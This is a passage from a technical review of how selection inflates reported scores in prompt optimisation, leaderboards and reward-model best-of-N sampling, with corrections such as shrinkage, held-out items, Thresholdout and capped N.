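Hu and Tang checked how well a formula for fixed candidates describes these steps. Their model combines shared noise and own noise with a distribution of true effects, which they estimated from earlier pilot runs. It also accounts for the loop accepting only measured improvements. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the measured overstatement averaged 9.1 points with 16 items, compared with 9.0 in the model. It averaged 3.2 points with 64 items, compared with 3.8 in the model, and 0.1 with 256 items, compared with 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. In individual settings with 16 items, the measured overstatement was 1.9 points where the model gave 5.9, and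 12.9 where the model gave 7.0.

In later rounds, the model overestimated how much the gains were inflated. With 16 items, the measured gain from rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction was 5.2 points too high, while the model predicted 9.7. A likely reason is that an instruction that scored well by luck is hard to beat on the same items. A new candidate has to be truly better or even luckier, which keeps out some candidates whose gains are mostly noise. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in".

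Drawing new selection items in every round would prevent lock-in, but it may not produce a better instruction. In a small test on TREC with 64 items and three runs, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites with fresh items as with reused ones, but its true gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Most proposed rewrites were harmful, and each new set of items gave them another chance to score well.

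### Correcting the reported gain

Most of the average error is removed when each accepted rewrite's lead over the other candidates in its round is shrunk by a factor the loop estimates from its own scores. The table gives results for 151 runs with 16 selection items. The last three rows come from scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on items the loop never used for selection.

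| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage has a small average error overall because large errors in different settings cancel. When the loop accepted any measured improvement, the average error within individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage uses the differences between candidates in the same round, so it cannot detect luck they all inherited from the current instruction.

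Testing on 64 untouched items takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses on its candidates. This removes the average error, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, roughly as much as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Measuring a gain to within a few points would take a few hundred items. If the selection set is large, the loop's own score can be more accurate than an estimate from a small untouched set. With 256 selection items, the loop's score had a root mean squared error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for 64 untouched items.

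A stricter rule for accepting rewrites might seem to deal with the cause. Hu and Tang tried three in their main study:

- a significance test, which requires clear evidence that the new instruction is better;
- select-then-confirm, which picks a rewrite on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half;
- a Bayesian rule, which accepts a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive, given the results of pilot runs.

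Stricter rules did better in tests of single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, accepting any measured improvement lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, whereas the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. Over complete runs, however, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC with the two models. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted only two rewrites, compared with 22 under simple acceptance, so it missed most of the early rewrites that really helped.

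### Automatic prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two published optimisers. GEPA asks a language model to study failures and rewrite a prompt, then returns the prompt with the best score on a validation set that it uses throughout the search. MIPROv2 first writes a list of instructions and then searches among them. The table compares the gain on the validation set with the gain on 600 unused items, averaged over five runs. GEPA's budget was 1,000 evaluations, each testing one prompt on one item.

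| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures describe the validation scores that the optimisers use internally. The paper that introduced GEPA reports its gains on separate test sets.

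A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not lead to better prompts, probably because it left less of the budget for searching. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 items, but only 9 when it had 256. MIPROv2 tried nearly the same instructions with either set, and the larger one doubled its true gain on TREC.

Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula for fixed candidates predicts from the number of prompts collected. On TREC after 2,250 evaluations, for example, it was 26.5 points against a predicted 14.1. GEPA has already used the same items to choose which prompts to keep, so their scores are too high before the final choice. MIPROv2's list of prompts does not depend on the validation scores, and with 16 items its overstatement was below the prediction, at 5.5 points against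 9.0 on TREC and 6.6 against 7.7 on Banking77.

The overstatement can get worse when little real improvement is left. When GEPA started from its best earlier prompt and used 16 validation items, the reported further gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, while the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Copying answers into the prompt can also raise a score, and *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained a similar gap. The study used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks and by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to the training questions, but the prompt raised the reward on those questions by only 0.090, so the copied answers had hardly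 helped. The validation tasks also shared no topics with the training questions, so the copied answers could not have raised the validation score much.

The researchers attribute the gap to selection on a small sample scored by a noisy language-model judge. Their figures make this plausible. The variation between tasks implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks. Across three runs, the gap between the validation gain and the held-out gain ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, or about half to two and a half standard errors.

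Evaluation items can also influence a prompt search through feedback. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) let GPT-5 revise prompts for up to three rounds and showed it the results on validation items from the second round on. Across the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. The ten runs on subjects from the knowledge test MMLU had similar gains on validation and test items, at 2.9 and 2.6 points. The other seven runs gained 15.0 points on validation items and 8.9 on test items.

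Choosing the highest score cannot explain the whole difference, because eight runs in the study kept the last prompt instead of the best one. Most validation sets had only 14 to 32 items, and the optimiser could adapt its revisions to them. In an extra experiment, the final prompt scored 95.3% on the test items when the optimiser received them as feedback, and 73.4% when it did not. A correction based on κ_K assumes that the candidates were not built to fit the items, so it would miss most of such an increase.

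### The best of 36 prompts

A team that runs several optimisers and reports the final prompt with the best test-set score is still selecting on the test set, even if the searches used separate data. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much chance contributes to this choice. Their prompts asked a model whether online comments were toxic. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments) for whichever of eight identity groups it handled worst.

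The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov resampled the test items to simulate how large the largest of the 36 errors would be by chance alone. This error averaged 2.7 points and was at least 1.9 points in 74% of the resamples. The reported gain is therefore not evidence that any prompt was better than the starting one.

The same test did find a real effect on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 expected from chance alone (p = 0.014).

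Across the study's three sets of test data, the expected chance gain was about three times as large for the worst group's score as for balanced accuracy on all items. With eight groups of equal size, each group's score has √8, or about 2.8, times the noise of the overall score. Which group is worst can also change from one prompt to the next. A team that took κ_K from a table and the standard error from the whole test set would deduct far too little for chance.

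### Evaluating the whole search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, evaluate the search procedure rather than the one prompt it selects. Their main measure is the accuracy, on new items, of the prompt that a search with a given budget would return, averaged over the development items the search might have received and over its random choices. Evaluating a training method differs from evaluating one checkpoint in the same way.

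Their method, SIREN, estimates a narrower quantity. It begins after the search has ended, keeps a fixed shortlist of prompts, and requires evaluation items that the search never used:

1. Split the evaluation items at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights.
3. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten splits and average the results.

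To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN multiplies each item's influence on the estimate by a random normal number, then repeats this many times with new random numbers. An item's influence includes its direct effect through the scores in step 3 and its indirect effect through the weights in step 2. The calculation doesn't require another search.

The weight of a prompt with score s is proportional to exp(s/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. If the top prompt received all the weight, the estimate would jump whenever one item changed the winner, and the usual normal approximation would fail. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, 95% intervals based on the top prompt contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

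With the smooth weights used in the experiments, however, the rule is close to picking a prompt from the shortlist at random. The experiments used τ = 1 with accuracies written as fractions, so two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 60% receive weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. A team that plans to release the best prompt would need a much smaller τ, which would bring back some of the instability.

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two kinds of prompt search. On average, the highest score on the evaluation items was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is the accuracy of the smooth rule, so any real advantage of the best prompt also counts as error. When they compared each method with fresh-data accuracy under its own rule, the average absolute errors were 0.22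 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. Most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points was therefore the difference between the best prompt and a typical one, and very little was inflation.

SIREN's proof assumes that the number of prompts stays fixed as the number of evaluation items grows, and that the shortlist does not depend on those items. The interval does not account for how much the result would vary if the team reran the search. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

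### Limiting what the evaluation reveals

Another approach lets people reuse the items but restricts what they learn from them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a "reusable holdout", whose main algorithm is Thresholdout. An analyst can examine a training set freely but can reach the holdout items only through the algorithm. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new model, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two sets:

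- If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.

Most answers therefore reveal only that the training set was not misleading. The added noise limits how much any single holdout item affects an answer. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the analyst from fitting later models closely to those items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that the guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing all earlier answers. The number of holdout items required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget, so the method works best when the training set is usually right.

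*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a team its best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a step η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the team sees the old score again and learns only that it has not improved enough. This stops the coin-flip strategy, because nearly all the random lists leave the displayed score unchanged.

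The guarantee follows from counting the possible displays. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the display can change at most about 1/η times. Over k submissions, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences of displays is about (1/η) ln(k/η). If one score would have an error of order 1/√n, the largest error over all these sequences is of order √(ln(k/η)/(ηn)). Rounding adds an error of η. The two are equal when η³ is about ln(k/η)/n, so with high probability the displayed score stays within order

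(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the best true accuracy among the submissions so far. This estimates the best attainable value, not the true accuracy of the submission that came first. Blum and Hardt do not promise an accurate score for every submission, which is how they avoid an earlier result that rules out such guarantees for algorithms of this kind.

The rule also performed well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, but the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 500 items, n^(−1/3) is about 13 points, even without the logarithm and the constant factor. Reducing it to 1 point would take a million items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that if a participant uses M accounts, M times as many items are needed.

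Hu and Tang's loop shows that limiting feedback cannot make up for having too few items. The only feedback from their selection set was which instruction to keep, but with 16 items this still inflated the final score by 13 to 20 points.

### Why older test sets survived years of reuse

In practice, reuse has often done much less harm than these results might suggest. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Overuse of the old images should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had seen the most earlier results, but improvements on the old images usually brought improvements at least as large on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the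 new images were slightly harder.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants repeatedly saw their scores on one set of items, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The size of the test sets explains much of this. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 equally good models will score about 0.3 points too high. For 80 equally good prompts and 16 items, the same calculation gives about 12 points, close to what Hu and Tang measured after 20 rounds of four rewrites.

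Similarity between the models also reduces the harm from reusing test items, because similar models share most of their noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points out that this still allows real progress, since two models that are 85% similar can differ by 15 points in accuracy. A test set can also be reused more when accuracy is higher, because scores near 100% vary less.

None of these protections is strong in a prompt search with a few dozen items. Hu and Tang found that rewriting an instruction often changed many answers, and an automated loop can test more candidates in a day than a research group once tested in a year. The 2019 findings are good evidence that large benchmarks can stay reliable when people reuse them, but they provide little evidence about small validation sets that an optimiser reuses.

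### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a small group of companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and publish only their preferred variant's score. One company had tested 27 variants this way. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The paper also tested submissions on the real leaderboard, where extra submissions could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

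LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure did not come from Arena data. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen variance, and that choice determined the result.

A rough calculation supports the objection to the number. Since κ_10 is 1.54, a gain of 100 points from choosing the best of 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, sampling noise in a score is only about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. The best of 10 equally good variants would score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. Variants receive different votes on different questions, so little of this noise cancels between them.

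Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, and users benefit from that part if the company releases the version it tested. New votes on new questions after the release gradually remove the part due to luck, as long as the leaderboard keeps updating the score. They don't remove the advantage of being allowed to test more variants. A company that may test 27 variants can find a better one than a company that is equally good at building models but may test only one.

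## Outputs ranked by a reward model

A team can also select among answers after choosing a model and prompt wording. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. A reward model is usually a language model with a numerical output, trained to predict which answers people prefer or which are correct.

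The checkpoint team made one choice using all 500 items, and each checkpoint's lucky and unlucky items largely cancelled before the team compared scores. Best-of-N makes a new choice for every prompt, so 500 prompts with N = 16 mean 500 choices among 16 answers. Each answer has a single score, and the averaging over prompts happens only after every choice has favoured positive errors.

### Whose score the team reports

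If the team reports the reward model's average score for the chosen answers, that average is inflated because the team used the same scores to choose them.

If an independent grader scores the chosen answers, for example by checking them against an answer key, selection does not inflate the score. The grader must not have been used to choose the answers, and its errors must be unrelated to the reward model's. A language model used as the grader would fail the second condition if both it and the reward model overrate long answers.

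Inflation returns if the team uses the independent score to choose N, the reward model or the temperature (the amount of randomness in the answers) and then reports the highest result. This is ordinary selection among K settings. If 20 settings were equally good and each had as much noise of its own as each of the 20 checkpoints, the best score on 500 prompts would be 1.8 points too high. Using more prompts would reduce this inflation, and rescoring the chosen setting on fresh prompts would remove it.

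### Quality plus error

The inflation in the reward model's own score is easiest to calculate when both quality and error are normal. For one answer, write

R = Q + E,

where R is the reward, Q the true quality and E the reward model's error. Suppose Q and E are independent, average zero over the model's answers to a prompt, and have variances σ_Q² and σ_E². The highest of N rewards then averages

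κ_N √(σ_Q² + σ_E²),

where κ_N is the expected normal maximum. As in shrinkage, an answer with reward R has an expected quality of λR, where the slope λ is the reliability:

λ = σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

This also holds for the chosen answer, and the rest of its reward is error.

With both variances equal to 1 and N = 16, the standard deviation of the rewards is √2 = 1.41 and κ_16 is 1.77. The chosen answer has an average reward of 2.50 but an average true quality of 1.25, so the reward overstates quality by 1.25 on average. A perfect reward model would choose answers with an average quality of 1.77, so 2.50 overestimates even the best attainable average. A grader whose errors are independent of the reward model's would give the chosen answers an average score of 1.25. If the grader's errors had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's, the average score would be 1.87.

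*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same slope, and *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for the gap. Hu and Tang apply this relationship to prompt rewrites and identify it as the breeder's equation, in which the offspring's gain equals the selected parents' advantage over the population average multiplied by heritability.

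Selection still helps in this model. With 1,000 answers, the reward rises to 4.58 and true quality to 2.29, so quality keeps improving, but half as fast as the reward.

### More prompts leave the gap unchanged

The gap is 1.25 whether there are 100 prompts or 10,000. For a team that could see true quality, using more prompts would only reduce the standard error of the measured gap, from about 0.08 with 100 prompts to 0.008 with 10,000.

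A correction based on the ratio of candidates to items therefore cannot work. With 16 answers per prompt, that ratio is 0.16 for 100 prompts and 0.0016 for 10,000. The random-matrix factor √γ would divide the reward by 1.09 in the first case and by 1.0008 in the second, but the correct divisor is 2 in both.

The item-by-item corrections don't work here either, because they estimate noise from how irregularly a candidate's results vary across items, and each answer belongs to only one prompt. Running the reward model again doesn't help, since it normally returns the same score with the same error. The spread of rewards can't be used to separate quality from error. A variance of 2 could be half quality and half error, or nine tenths quality and one tenth error. The chosen answers would have an average reward of 2.50 in both cases, but their average true quality would be 1.25 in the first and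 2.25 in the second.

The team needs independent labels to tell these cases apart. It could grade four randomly chosen answers to each of 100 prompts and measure how steeply the grades rise with reward within each prompt. In the example, this would estimate the slope of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, and the chosen answers' true quality to within about 0.07. Grading 400 chosen answers directly would give their average quality to within about 0.04, without assuming that quality rises linearly with reward. The team would have to repeat that grading for each N, whereas it could use one slope for every N as long as the relationship stays linear.

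Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on the loss from best-of-N that doesn't require normal errors. The part of the bound due to the reward model's errors is of order √(Nε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and does not include the number of prompts. The factor N arises because choosing among N answers makes any particular answer at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error among chosen answers is at most Nε². In the example, this limits the gap to 4, about three times its actual size. Huang and colleagues also show that the loss grows almost this fast in some problems.

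### Over-optimisation curves

In the normal model, true quality always rises with N. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that this does not always hold for real reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. They then chose answers by proxy score and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

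The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

gold score = d(α − βd), with d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The quantity d² is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers' distribution has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

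The first term, αd, closely matches the normal model. For any N from 2 to 60,000, κ_N is about 1.3 times d, so a quality gain proportional to κ_N is also nearly proportional to d. The second term, βd², departs from the normal model. Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

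Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training comparisons also raised the gold score, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More training data for the reward model can therefore reduce the gap, unlike more evaluation prompts. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of training data affects the result, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes training methods without a separate reward model.

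### Heavy-tailed errors

One possible reason for a fall is that very large errors are too common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the average quality of answers with reward above a threshold t changes as t rises. Raising t has much the same effect as raising N.

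The following results assume that error and quality are independent and that their tails have some regularity. If the error's tail is heavy and the quality's tail is sufficiently lighter, average quality returns to that of an ordinary answer as the reward increases, because an extreme reward most likely comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the reward increases.

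Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the limits for best-of-N itself when quality has a highest possible value.

| Reward model's errors | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises to the highest possible value |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off between the average and the highest value |
| Student t (heavy tails) | Returns to the average |
| Normal, with the widest spread at one level of quality | Moves to that level, even if it is below average |

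A test with a limited N can miss a heavy tail. In the simulations with Student t errors, quality had always clearly fallen by N = 512 when the errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The last row of the table shows that a fall can happen without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed, errors average zero at every level of quality, and only answers of middling quality have any error. The highest rewards then go to middling answers, because only they can have a large positive error.

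For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this starts to matter. Suppose correct answers have normal rewards with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. The highest reward in each group is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the wider spread, the wrong answers' maximum catches up at about

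N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Wrong answers could have a wider spread if, for instance, some are written in a style that the reward model overrates. The turning point, N*, is very sensitive to this spread. With a difference in means of 1 and σ_c = 1, N* is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5, about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. The formula only approximates the best value, and it assumes that N is large.

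Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards for wrong answers often varied more. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the rewards were mostly close to normally distributed. They therefore suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on quality. These results make dependence on quality a more likely explanation than heavy tails, although neither study searched the whole range of possible answers.

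### How often accuracy falls

Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+, the answers in the top eighth by reward were less accurate than average. Choosing by reward gave lower accuracy than choosing at random with Starling-7B (by 16.5 points), InternLM2-7B (17.1 points) and Nemotron-340B (7.6 points). With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when there were two answers to choose from and was 5.9 points lower with 32.

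A reward model's average accuracy across all answers could in principle hide such a failure, because with N = 64, half of all choices come from roughly the top 1% of rewards. In practice, the model's overall ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as its accuracy at the top did. The spread of the highest rewards, which can be measured without the labels that both accuracy measures require, predicted the failures no better than guessing.

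### Changing the choice

Most proposed corrections change which answer the system returns but leave the reward model's reported score inflated. The simplest is to limit N. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to choose a limit and the other half to test it. In the six failing combinations, accuracy was 9.2 points higher than with N = 32. The average gain across all 65 combinations was 0.85 points.

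*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled answers to find the N at which further candidates stop helping. The method can also tune a softer rule, which picks answers at random but favours those with higher rewards. In one test, where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

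Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, true reward can have as many turning points as the curve of true quality against reward rank. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, which allows at most one, is therefore too strong. If quality is high at middling ranks, low above them, high again near the top and low at the very top, true reward can rise and fall twice. Stopping at the first fall would then miss the higher peak.

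Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the rewards for one prompt and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates N* and stops there. The rule improved accuracy where ordinary best-of-N declined, but it relies on the assumption that the rewards separate into two groups and that the higher group is the correct one.

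*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward of unusual answers. It trains a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and uses the network's prediction error as the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Choose the answer with | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
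|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The first figure in each pair is the highest of several test scores, so it is probably slightly inflated. The figures at N = 512 don't have this problem. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty, so much of the improvement there came from preferring typical answers.

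Huang and colleagues also limit how strongly the choice favours high rewards. Their method excludes answers below a reward cutoff and selects among the rest with a probability that rises in proportion to their reward. They prove that true quality then stays above a fixed floor however large N becomes. The ideal strength of this limit depends on the reward model's mean squared error, and estimating that error again requires labelled answers.
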